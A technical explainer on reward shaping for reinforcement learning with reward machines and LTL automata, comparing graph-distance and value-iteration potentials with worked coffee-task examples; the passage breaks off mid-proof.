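# Reward shaping from automaton distance to acceptance: how it is computed, and when it misleads a learning agent

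## Tasks written as automata, and rewards shaped by a potential

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Someone has to write the rule that determines the reward. For a task with several stages, such as fetching coffee and carrying it to an office, the simplest rule gives a reward only once, at the end, so an agent that has never reached the end has no reward to learn from.

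One remedy is to write the task as a finite automaton, a diagram of stages joined by arrows, and to give the agent extra reward according to how close it is to the accepting state, the stage at which the task is complete. If the extra reward takes a particular form, the best way to behave does not change. The extra reward may not speed up learning, though, because one arrow can take the agent a single step and the next a thousand, so closeness in the diagram may not match how many steps are left.

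### Learning from a reward at the end

The usual model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s'|s, a) of reaching state s' after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a, s') for each such transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state and the reward depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9, the discount factor in all the worked examples here, a reward of 1 adds 1 to the return on the first step and 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, on the twentieth (own arithmetic; "own" marks any calculation or inference not taken from a source).

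The agent does not know the probabilities or the reward rule in advance. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for this situation, keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step the algorithm moves that number part of the way towards a new target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ]

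Here α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions a' available in s'. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random to keep exploring. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely, and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to the true values. Deep Q-networks replace the table with a neural network and lose that guarantee.

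Suppose that the only reward is a 1 at the end of a task that takes at least twenty steps, and that the table starts at zero. Until the agent first reaches the end, every update replaces a zero with a zero, and the agent acts at random. The first success changes only the entry for the last step. The entry for the step before it changes only when the agent next takes that step, and so on back to the start, which takes at least twenty updates in the right order (own arithmetic). Researchers call such a reward sparse. In a longer task, the first success is less likely, and more updates are needed before the reward affects the entry for the first step.

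### The coffee task as an automaton

The running example comes from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). An agent moves in four directions on a grid that represents an office building. It picks up coffee by stepping on one kind of marked cell, delivers it by stepping on another, and breaks a decoration if it steps on a cell that holds one. The task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking a decoration. A reward rule that depends only on the agent's position cannot express this task, because an agent on the office cell should get the reward only if it has been to the coffee first. Rewards that depend on history in this way are non-Markovian.

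The rule depends on a record of the relevant events. The programmer chooses a handful of propositions, here "coffee", "office" and "decoration", each true or false at every step. A labelling function maps each transition in the environment to its label, the set of propositions true at that step. On most cells of the grid, the label is the empty set.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact way to say which sequences of labels count as success. It adds operators for time, such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always", to ordinary logic. The formula for the coffee task is "always no decoration, and eventually coffee, followed eventually by office". In *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a robot looks after a patient under the formula "eventually medication, and no medication until lunch". Small omissions matter in such formulas. *LTL and Beyond*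 (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) adds a clause to the coffee task that lets the agent, once it has the coffee, be at the office only at the final step. Without that clause, the agent could collect the reward a second time by standing there. Original LTL describes infinite sequences, so for tasks that end, researchers use LTLf, a variant for finite sequences.

Software can translate any LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA has a finite set of states, including one initial state and some accepting states, and a transition function that maps each pair of state and label to exactly one next state. It reads one label per time step and accepts a sequence if it is in an accepting state when the sequence ends. In the worst case, the size of the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, although Camacho and colleagues point to tools that work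 well in practice.

A reward machine is an automaton of this kind with rewards as its output. In the general version each state outputs a whole reward function, which may look at the environment's states and actions. In a simple reward machine each transition outputs a number, and that is enough for the coffee task:

| Automaton state | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee) | neither coffee nor decoration | u₀ | 0 |
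| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | bad terminal state | 0 |
| u₁ (coffee held) | neither office nor decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | office, no decoration | good terminal state | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | bad terminal state | 0 |

Both terminal states end the episode. One is accepting, and the other is a trap state, from which no sequence of labels leads to acceptance. In this table the agent receives no penalty for a broken decoration, but it can no longer earn the reward. Alechina and Logan's *Lecture 2*, from a university course, instead assigns a reward of minus infinity to any transition into a terminal state that is not accepting.

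To act well, the agent has to know both where it is and how much of the task is done. The pair (s, u) of environment state and automaton state is the product state, and the reward is Markovian again over product states. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a policy gets the same return in the product as in the original problem, so Q-learning or any other standard method applies without change. A grid of 100 cells with two non-terminal automaton states makes 200 product states (own arithmetic). The reward is still sparse, however, since only one of the six rows in the table gives any.

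### Adding reward without changing the task

Adding a bonus for each sign of progress is an obvious remedy for a sparse reward, but the agent may learn to collect the bonus without reaching the goal. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for driving towards the goal, with no penalty for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the failure with a row of four states before a goal. Every move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the agent gets 3 extra for each forward move, moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1. With no discount, the agent can earn more by repeating these two moves forever than by reaching the goal.

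The fault lies in paying for progress and never charging for its loss. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general repair. Attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and add to the task's own reward on each transition the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

In Klassen's row the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still earns 3 extra, but a backward move now loses 3, so the round trip is as unprofitable as it was under the original reward. In a task with an automaton, the potential is defined on product states (s, u), where s is the environment state and u is the automaton state. The potentials of main interest here depend only on u.

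The reason that this form is safe shows up when one adds the shaping rewards over an episode. Take three steps through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and write Φ₀ to Φ₃ for their potentials. The discounted sum is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each potential in the middle enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, and cancels. Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. For an episode of N steps, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out,

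shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The sum does not depend on the states the agent visits between the first and the last. The term Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot favour one policy over another. If the potential of the last state is zero, Φ(s₀) is the only term left.

A short episode of the coffee task shows the cancellation in numbers. Let the potential be 0.9 in u₀, 1 in u₁ and 0 in both terminal states; these are the values v*(u), the best discounted return from each automaton state if the agent could choose any label at every step. The agent finds the coffee on its second step and delivers it on its fifth (own arithmetic):

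| Step | Automaton move | Shaping reward F | F discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₀ to u₀ | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 | −0.0900 |
| 2 | u₀ to u₁ | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | u₁ to u₁ | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | −0.0810 |
| 4 | u₁ to u₁ | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | −0.0729 |
| 5 | u₁ to good terminal state | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.6561 |

The last column adds up to −0.9, which is −Φ(u₀). The task's own reward contributes 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, so the shaped return is −0.2439. An agent that delivers only on the eighth step gets 0.4783 without shaping and −0.4217 with it. An agent that breaks a decoration gets 0 without shaping and −0.9 with it. Shaping lowers all three returns by 0.9, so the order of the episodes stays the same.

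Telescoping deals with single episodes. The theorem of Ng and colleagues covers chance as well, and the proof takes a few lines. The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation: Q*(s, a) is the expectation of r + γ max Q*(s', a'). Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s') to the reward and take it away again inside the maximum. The result has the form of the Bellman equation for the shaped reward r + F, with Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) where Q*(s, a) used to be. So the optimal values of the shaped problem are

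Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtraction is the same for every action in a given state, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the same identity holds for the values of any fixed policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task. Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that the potential form is necessary, in the sense that any other added reward can make a wrong policy optimal unless one assumes more about the MDP.

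The identity also suggests that a good potential would be close to the optimal value V*(s). If Φ(s) were equal to V*(s), the optimal value of the shaped problem would be zero in every state, and learning would be easy. V* isn't known before learning, so an automaton potential is a guess at it from the task description alone.

### The condition on terminal states

The invariance guarantee requires all terminal states to have the same potential. Grześ gives a small example in which they don't. An agent in a state with potential 0 can move to either of two terminal states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1,000; the second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. With shaping, the first move is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above 10/99, about 0.1, the agent prefers the terminal state with no reward. Its preference changes because the telescoped sum includes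 γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the agent ends up and therefore on its actions.

Grześ asks for the potential to be zero wherever an episode stops, not just equal across terminal states. The coffee task shows why if both terminal states have potential −2 (own arithmetic). An episode that delivers the coffee on step N then has a shaped return of 0.9ᴺ⁻¹ − 2 × 0.9ᴺ, or −0.8 × 0.9ᴺ⁻¹, apart from the constant Φ(s₀). This return is negative and shrinks towards zero the longer the agent waits, so the best policy is never to deliver. The original theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the process stays in the terminal state for ever and keeps receiving γΦ − Φ at each step. The discounted sum of those rewards exactly cancels the −2 × 0.9ᴺ term. Ordinary learning code stops the episode and leaves those rewards out, so it matches the theorem only if the terminal potential is zero, which makes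 both the term and the missing rewards zero.

The rule also applies to episodes that a time limit cuts short. The state in which time runs out counts as terminal for that episode, so its potential should be zero there, even if the same state has its ordinary potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another episode. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that, in the coffee task, the designer cannot use the potential to steer the agent away from the decorations, because the rule prevents the bad terminal state from having a lower potential than the good one.

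The guarantee concerns only optimal policies. An agent may need far more steps to behave well with one potential than with another, even when the guarantee holds for both.

### How the idea developed

History-dependent rewards in temporal logic date back to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove in 1996, and potentials that count subgoals are as old as the invariance theorem. In one of their original experiments, Ng and colleagues used a grid on which the agent had to visit four numbered flags in order and then a goal. The state recorded the flags collected so far, and the potential increased with the number of flags. This record is effectively an automaton with five edges (own inference).

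Potentials on automata proper were first used in planning, where the program knows the transition probabilities and searches ahead instead of learning by trial. *Decision-Making with Non-Markovian Rewards*, a 2017 technical report by Camacho, Chen and colleagues, applied them to planners that look only a few steps ahead and so seldom see the reward of a long task. The method translates the LTLf formula into a DFA, adds the DFA's state to the MDP's state, and shapes the reward with a potential on the DFA's state. The 2018 version assigned potentials of 0, 50 and 100 to the three states of the lunch-and-medication automaton and listed several ways to choose such numbers, including the graph distance to acceptance. Because the accepting state has a potential of 100 rather than zero, Camacho and colleagues added a compulsory last action that takes back the remaining potential, which has the same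 effect as the zero potential that Grześ requires.

Also in 2018, Toro Icarte, Klassen, Valenzano and McIlraith introduced reward machines for agents that must learn without a model. A year later, Camacho and colleagues combined the two lines of work in *LTL and Beyond*. They translated several formal languages into reward machines and proposed computing the potential by value iteration, treating the machine itself as a small MDP. The fullest account is by Toro Icarte and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2022. It restricts the method to simple reward machines, because a potential computed from the machine alone cannot account for rewards that depend on the environment's states and actions.

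## Two measures of how much of the task remains: graph distance and value iteration

A potential on the automaton needs one number for each state. Designers usually either count the edges that remain before acceptance or compute the best discounted reward still available if the agent could choose every label. Both computations need only the automaton, so a designer can run them before the agent takes a step.

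### Counting edges

The automaton distance d(u) is the smallest number of edges on any path from state u to an accepting state. A single breadth-first search finds this distance for every state by starting at the accepting states, which have distance 0, and following edges backwards. New states found in the first round get distance 1, those found in the second get distance 2, and so on until a round finds no new states. States that the search never reaches are trap states, and their distance is infinite.

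The graph has a single edge from u to u' if one or more labels take the automaton from u to u'. In the coffee task, the good terminal state has distance 0, u₁ has distance 1 because "office" leads from it to acceptance, and u₀ has distance 2 because "coffee" leads from it to u₁. The search never reaches the bad terminal state.

### Value iteration on the coffee task

To compute the automaton value v*(u), Toro Icarte and colleagues turn the reward machine into a small MDP whose states are the machine's states and whose actions are the labels. Choosing a label moves the machine deterministically to the state given by its transition function and earns that transition's reward. The agent in this MDP can pick the label "coffee" and be in u₁ one step later, without having to walk to the coffee. The office grid has eight propositions (coffee, mail, office, decoration and four locations named A to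 D), so the agent has 2⁸ = 256 labels to choose from in each state (own arithmetic).

Value iteration solves this MDP by repeated improvement of a guess:

1. Set v(u) = 0 for every state, including the terminal ones.
2. Set e to 1. This variable holds the largest change in the latest sweep through the states, and any value above 0 starts the loop.
3. While e is above 0, reset e to 0 and go through the non-terminal states one by one. For each state u, compute v' = max over all labels of [reward + γ v(next state)].
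4. If |v(u) − v'| is larger than e, set e to it. Then store v' as the new v(u).
5. When a whole sweep has changed nothing, return v.

On the coffee machine, 256 labels per state come down to three different outcomes: stay, advance, or break a decoration. With γ = 0.9, and u₀ before u₁ in each sweep, the computation runs as follows (own arithmetic):

| Sweep | u₀: stay, coffee, decoration | New v(u₀) | u₁: stay, office, decoration | New v(u₁) | e |
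|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.9, 0 | 0.9 | 0.9, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81, 0.9, 0 | 0.9 | 0.9, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first sweep, only u₁ is next to a reward, so only its value changes. In the second sweep, the label "coffee" leads from u₀ to u₁, which now has a value of 1, so u₀ gets a value of 0.9 after one step of discounting. The third sweep changes neither value, so the loop ends. If the program visited u₁ before u₀, two sweeps would be enough. The terminal states keep their initial value of 0 because step 3 skips them. The older version of the algorithm, in Camacho and colleagues' *LTL and Beyond*, has no terminal states. Each end state instead has a self-loop with a reward of 0, so its value is also 0.

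The stopping rule suits tasks that give a reward only once. Consider a machine with a single state that gives a reward of 1 on every step. The successive values are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10, and in exact arithmetic e never reaches 0, so a program needs to use a small tolerance instead (own inference). Toro Icarte and colleagues also note that faster methods exist for deterministic MDPs. They use −v*(u) as the potential. The minus sign matters for learning but does not affect how v* relates to distance.

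### One reward gives the same ranking

Suppose that the machine's only reward is a 1 on the edge into acceptance. A path of n edges from u to acceptance then collects its reward on the n-th step, where it is worth γⁿ⁻¹. Since γ is below 1, the shortest path is worth most, and so for every unfinished state with a finite distance

v*(u) = γ^(d(u)−1)

A trap state has the value 0. Breadth-first search therefore gives all the information that value iteration gives in such a task, and the two measures put the unfinished states in the same order (own derivation). They differ in spacing. For a chain of five edges with γ = 0.9:

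| Edges left | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v*(u) | 0.6561 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Gain from one edge forward | 0.0729 | 0.081 | 0.09 | 0.1 | – |

Each edge reduces the distance by exactly 1, but it raises v* by less the further the agent is from the end. In a task of fifty edges, the initial state has a value of about 0.0057, and the first edge raises it by only about 0.0006 (own arithmetic).

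The formula does not hold for the accepting state, where it would give γ⁻¹, about 1.11. Value iteration gives that state 0, the same as a trap state, because the agent can earn no more reward from either. The invariance guarantee also requires a value of 0 at the end of an episode.

### Several rewards can reverse it

With more than one reward, distance and value can point in opposite directions. Take a courier who can deliver either a letter, for a reward of 1, or a parcel, for a reward of 5. The parcel needs a stamp before delivery, and either delivery ends the task (own example):

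| Automaton state | d(u) | v*(u) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing held | 2 | 4.05 |
| Letter held | 1 | 1 |
| Parcel held, no stamp | 2 | 4.5 |
| Parcel held, stamped | 1 | 5 |

Picking up the letter reduces the distance from 2 to 1, which counts as progress, while picking up the parcel does not reduce it. But picking up the letter also cuts the value sharply, from 4.05 to 1, and picking up the parcel raises it. The measures disagree because distance does not include the size of the reward at the end of the path, whereas value iteration weighs size against delay. The letter would have the higher value only if the parcel needed at least 17 edges after pick-up.

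The construction in *LTL and Beyond* produces larger machines of this sort. The designer writes a list of formulas and assigns a reward to each. Camacho and colleagues translate each formula into a DFA and run the DFAs in parallel, so each state of the machine records the current state of every DFA. The reward for a transition is the sum of the rewards for the formulas whose DFAs are in an accepting state after it. Three DFAs with four states each produce a machine with up to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 states.

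In such a machine, one DFA may accept while another does not, so there is no single "accepting state". Before counting edges, the designer has to decide whether to count to the next reward, the largest one or the last one. Value iteration needs no such decision, but its values may fall as the agent makes progress, because v* counts the reward still to come. Suppose the first coffee gives a reward of 1 and the first mail gives 5, and the agent can get only one of them per step. The value is 5.9 at the start, 5 after the coffee alone, 1 after the mail alone and 0 after both (own arithmetic). The distance to having both is 2 at the start and 1 after either, so it doesn't show whether the agent still needs the mail or the coffee.

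### Formulas in use

Researchers have turned these quantities into potentials in several ways. The plainest is a straight line. In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the potential is

Φ(u) = |U| − d(u)

where |U| is the number of automaton states. No path without repeated states can have |U| edges or more, so the potential is positive wherever acceptance is reachable. The formula goes back to *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In both papers a program learns the automaton from the label sequences that the agent meets, and adds a state when no automaton of the present size fits them. Each added state raises |U| by 1, and with it the potential of every state whose distance has not changed (own inference).

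The formula gives trap states a potential of minus infinity. The 2020 paper replaces the infinite distance with a large number, such as 10⁶. In an automaton with four states, the accepting state then has a potential of 4 and the rejecting state has −999,996. Both states end the episode, and the invariance guarantee requires terminal potentials to be equal, so it no longer applies (own inference).

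Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, use the same formula for an agent whose unreliable sensors leave it unsure which automaton state it is in. The agent keeps a probability for each state, and its potential is the average of Φ(u) weighted by those probabilities. The infinite value is also a problem here. Their worked example multiplies minus infinity by a probability of 0 and counts the product as 0, but any probability above 0 would make the average minus infinity, so a program needs a finite substitute (own inference).

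An exponential form comes from robotics. Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines*, trained a simulated arm to pick up coloured blocks and place them in a container. They used

Φ(u) = γ^d(u)

for unfinished states, which is v*(u) multiplied by γ (own arithmetic). At the goal they set the potential to a constant c that satisfies 1 + γc = γ, so c is about −0.11 for γ = 0.9. The constant makes the last step come out even. Moving from distance 1 to the goal earns 1 from the task and γc − γ from shaping, which add up to 0. A step forward between unfinished states earns γ × γ^(d−1) − γ^d, which is 0 too.

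One of the two theorems accompanying the formula states that shaping preserves optimal and near-optimal solutions if all goal states have the same potential. As stated, this condition is too weak. A successful episode of n steps has a shaped return of γⁿ⁻¹(1 + γc) − Φ(u₀), where c is the shared goal potential, so a c below −1/γ penalizes success. The chosen c is safe because it makes 1 + γc equal to γ (own derivation).

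Under the other theorem, the optimal Q-value is 0 in every state if the agent can make each possible automaton transition with a single action and some action is certain to cause that transition. The potential then leaves the agent nothing to learn about the future, since the best action in each state is the one with an immediate reward of 0. Camacho and colleagues also argue that target values near zero make training large neural networks more stable.

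*Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, a follow-up paper by Camacho, Varley and colleagues, gives the optimal Q-values for stacking one block on another with γ = 0.7. With both blocks on the table, the arm is two edges from the goal and the potential is 0.49. A "place" action achieves nothing and earns 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.49 = −0.147. With a block in the gripper, the potential is 0.7, and a useless "pick" earns 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.21. Both results match the published values, and the right action has the value 0 in both states (own arithmetic).

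This version has no separate reward of 1 for success. The potential is 1 at the goal, and Camacho and colleagues require goal potentials to be positive and constant. In an episode that succeeds after n steps, the shaping rewards add up to γⁿ − Φ(u₀), so the reward for the task comes from the goal potential (own derivation).

The coffee task does not meet the condition on single actions, because walking to the coffee takes several moves. An agent that needs five steps to deliver can earn 0.6561 from the start, while v*(u₀) is 0.9. The gap comes from the walking, which the automaton does not record. If walking takes longer on one edge than on another, the gap also differs from state to state.

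Besides graph distance, Camacho and colleagues suggest another potential for planners in *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, called liveness preservation. It assigns 0 to trap states and the same positive constant c to every other state. This discourages the planner from ruining the task but doesn't encourage it to make progress. They also suggest fading any potential over time by multiplying it by the fraction of the time limit that remains. A potential of 100 would be worth 75 after five of twenty steps (own arithmetic). They cite a proof by Devlin and Kudenko that potentials can change over time without losing the guarantee.

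For a wildfire-prevention task, in which no cell should ever burn for more than two turns in a row, they set the potential to the full reward in accepting states and to 0 elsewhere. A "never" rule counts as satisfied until the agent breaks it, so every state except the trap is accepting, and this potential is the same as the liveness potential (own inference).

For the four-state coffee automaton and γ = 0.9, the formulas give these numbers (own arithmetic; c = 1 for liveness, and an infinite distance counts as 10⁶ in the linear formula):

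| Potential | u₀ | u₁ | Accepting state | Trap state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v*(u) | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| γ^d(u), task also pays 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0 |
| γ^d(u), no other reward | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of states − d(u) | 2 | 3 | 4 | −999,996 |
| Liveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The liveness potential is the same whether or not the agent has the coffee. With terminal potentials of 0, it also does not distinguish success from failure. It was meant for planners that run to a fixed time limit, where the agent can remain in the trap state for many steps.

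### How the encoding changes the distance

An automaton reads one label per edge, so in a DFA a path of n edges from u to acceptance corresponds to a sequence of n labels that completes the task from u. The distance d(u) is the length of the shortest such sequence. It depends only on which sequences complete the task from u, not on how the diagram is drawn (own derivation).

Software often minimises an automaton by merging states from which the same sequences lead to acceptance. Merged states have the same shortest sequence to acceptance, so minimisation does not change any distance. It also does not change v*(u), which depends only on the rewards that each sequence earns. The linear formula contains the number of states, so removing three redundant states lowers every finite potential by 3.

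The designer's choice of propositions has much more influence. In an experiment by Toro Icarte and colleagues, a simulated cheetah-like robot must reach point F as soon as possible. Their reward machine advances when the robot reaches B, C, D, E and F in turn, so the distance at the start is 5. If F were the only proposition, the distance would be 1. Both machines specify the same behaviour, because the robot runs along a line and must pass the other points to reach F (own inference).

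The block-placing task of Camacho, Varley and colleagues shows the same dependence. Their feature detectors detect what the gripper holds as well as where each block lies, so placing three blocks takes six edges (three picks and three places). Without the propositions about the gripper, the task would take three edges of two actions each. The distance would halve, and the theorem on zero Q-values would no longer apply (own inference).

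The link between distance and task is still weaker for tasks that never end, such as "visit a again and again, for ever". No finite sequence of labels completes such a task, so there is no shortest one to measure. Researchers use Büchi automata for these tasks, which accept an infinite run if it visits accepting states infinitely often. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) may allow a choice of next state early in a run, but not after the run reaches an accepting state. A designer can still count the edges to the nearest accepting state, but the count depends on where the construction put that state.

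Two small automata for "a occurs infinitely often" show this (own example). The first enters an accepting state every time it reads a, and the second only on every second a. Both accept exactly the same runs, because if a occurs infinitely often, so does every second a. But the distance from the start is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Both automata are deterministic, so they count as LDBAs. Some constructions also contain jumps that read no label, and the distance then depends on whether the designer counts a jump as an edge.

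### Labels that cannot occur

The definition of d(u) allows every label, including combinations that the environment never produces. The task "eventually a, eventually b and eventually c" shows how much this can matter. Its automaton has eight states, one for each set of propositions still missing, and it accepts when the set is empty. If a, b and c can all be true in one step, the label that contains all three leads from each of the seven unfinished states straight to acceptance. If only one can be true at a time, each edge removes at most one proposition (own arithmetic):

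| Propositions missing | d(u), any label | v*(u), any label | d(u), one at a time | v*(u), one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With every label allowed, the potential is flat. An agent that has found a and b has the same potential as one that has found nothing, so the shaping reward does not reflect its progress. Value iteration has the same weakness as counting, because step 3 of the algorithm takes its maximum over all labels.

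Formulas that designers actually write have this property. The formula for making a bridge in *LTL and Beyond* requires that wood eventually be true, with the factory true at the same step or later, and likewise for iron. A single step in which all three propositions are true satisfies it. An exact translation into a DFA therefore has distance 1 at the start, although the natural count is 3 (own inference).

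The coffee task has two published versions. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' version, the machine moves from u₀ to u₁ on any label with coffee and no decoration, so u₀ is two edges from acceptance. Parać and colleagues use the same office grid, but their edge from u₀ to u₁ requires coffee without office. They give u₀ and u₁ the same potential, 4 − 1 = 3, so their automaton must also have a direct edge from u₀ to acceptance, for a step on which the agent is at the coffee machine and the office at once. That step never happens unless the two share a cell, but the edge still keeps the potential constant from the start of the task until the delivery (own inference).

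The lunch-and-medication automaton of Camacho and colleagues also has a direct edge to acceptance. The automaton moves from q₀ to q₁ on lunch without medication, from q₁ to the accepting state q₂ on medication, and straight from q₀ to q₂ when both are true. The states' graph distances to q₂ are therefore 1, 1 and 0. Camacho and colleagues set the potentials by hand to 0, 50 and 100, which fit distances of 2, 1 and 0. Graph distance, which they suggest using, would have given q₀ and q₁ the same potential, and the robot would have got no credit for serving lunch.

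The coffee-and-mail machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues avoids the problem because no edge skips a stage. It has five edges between different states: two for getting coffee or mail from the start, two for getting the missing item from the states that follow, and one for reaching the office with both. The distances are 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the values are 0.81, 0.9, 0.9 and 1 (own arithmetic). No edge skips a stage because of how they specified the machine; a translation of the corresponding formula would contain an edge for picking up both items at once, as in the bridge task.

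A designer who knows the environment can delete the impossible edges before computing anything. In the office grid, each special cell has one mark, so only nine of the 256 labels are possible, including the empty one (own arithmetic). For the lunch automaton, a list of possible labels is not enough, because whether a label can occur depends on the automaton state. Lunch stays "ingested" after the meal, so the label with both propositions occurs in q₁ when the patient takes the medication. That label cannot occur in q₀ if the robot serves one thing per step. The designer therefore has to delete pairs of automaton state and label, in this case q₀ with the label that contains both propositions (own inference).

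The list can also come from demonstrations. Camacho and colleagues built the graph for their robot from recorded examples of success, and drew an edge only where one abstract state directly followed another in some example. Such a graph contains no impossible edges, but it may lack possible ones. All their demonstrations of the block-placing task placed red first, then green, then blue, so the graph has no state in which only the blue block is in place, and the definition assigns no distance to that state (own inference). This kind of error reduces the guidance the agent gets, but the invariance guarantee still holds if the designer gives such states any finite potential.

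*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata* also allows d(u) to be the length of the longest path to acceptance that repeats no state, which avoids the direct edge without requiring knowledge of the environment. In the paper's coffee automaton, the two definitions differ only at u₀, where the shortest path has one edge and the longest has two. With the paper's discount of 0.99, fetching the coffee earns a shaping reward of −0.03 under the shortest path, the same as standing still with the coffee in hand. Under the longest path it earns 0.97 (own arithmetic). The longest path also gives distances of 2, 1 and 0 for lunch and medication, and 3, 2 and 1 for the task with a, b and c.

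The longest path is misleading when the agent can actually take a shorter route. Suppose that an agent can finish a task with a alone, or with b, then c, then d. The longest path has three edges from the start and two after b, so the potential rewards the agent for starting on the long route. The shortest-path distance instead rises from 1 to 2 after b. The length of the longest path, unlike that of the shortest, also depends on which of several equivalent automata is used. If u₁ in the coffee automaton were split into two interchangeable copies, with the automaton switching between them on every uneventful step, the longest path from u₀ would grow from two edges to three for the same task (own example). The learning program in the 2020 paper avoids such copies by searching for an automaton with as few states as possible.

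## What the potential does to learning, and which sign it should have

Shaping is meant to speed up learning, but the invariance guarantee does not ensure that it will. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the known guarantees show that a shaping reward is safe, but not that it helps. For example, a potential of zero everywhere satisfies the theorem but has no effect. A potential that is highest at the start of the task also satisfies it, but can hold an agent back for a long time.

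Researchers disagree on the sign of automaton potentials. Toro Icarte and colleagues use −v*(u), which falls as the agent advances from u₀ to u₁ in the coffee task, while most others use a potential that rises. The sign affects only what the agent does before it has found an optimal policy.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

For tabular Q-learning, shaping with a potential has the same effect as adding the potential to the starting Q-values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this by comparing two learners. One starts with a table Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward in addition to the task's reward. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task's reward. If both go through the same sequence of steps, every update changes both tables by the same amount.

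The proof is by induction. Let Δ(s, a) be the total change to an entry so far, and assume that it is the same for both learners, as it is at the start, when it is zero. The size of the next update depends on the bracket in the Q-learning rule. For the learner with shaping, the bracket is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + Δ(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

and for the learner without shaping it is

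r + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + Φ(s') + Δ(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

Φ(s') is the same for every action a', so it comes out of the maximum as γΦ(s'). The two expressions are therefore equal, and the next change is equal too.

The tables still differ by Φ(s), but this difference is the same for every action in a given state, so an agent that chooses by comparing the actions in its current state, as the greedy and ε-greedy rules do, behaves the same with either table. A final step has no next state to look up, so the two brackets agree only if the terminal potential is zero (own derivation). Grześ derived the same condition from returns.

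In the coffee task, take Φ = v*, a learning rate of 0.5 and a shaped learner that starts at zero. When this learner takes a step in u₀ without finding coffee, it receives −0.09, and its entry moves from 0 to −0.045. The unshaped learner starts at 0.9 in u₀. Its target for the same step is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so its entry moves from 0.9 to 0.855. Both entries fall by 0.045 (own arithmetic).

Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and to other methods that learn from the difference between successive estimates. The result does not hold exactly for neural networks, where one update changes the values of many states at once, or for potentials that change during learning. With a table and a fixed potential, though, the potential can help only through the agent's starting values, so a designer can set those directly and leave the reward alone.

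### The automaton value is never too low

As a first guess, v*(u) errs in one direction only. Let V*(s, u) be the true optimal value of the product state (s, u). Then v*(u) ≥ V*(s, u) for every s. The proof needs only the definition of v* (own derivation):

1. Start the agent in (s, u) and let it follow any policy. The episode produces some sequence of labels, and the reward machine turns the labels into rewards.
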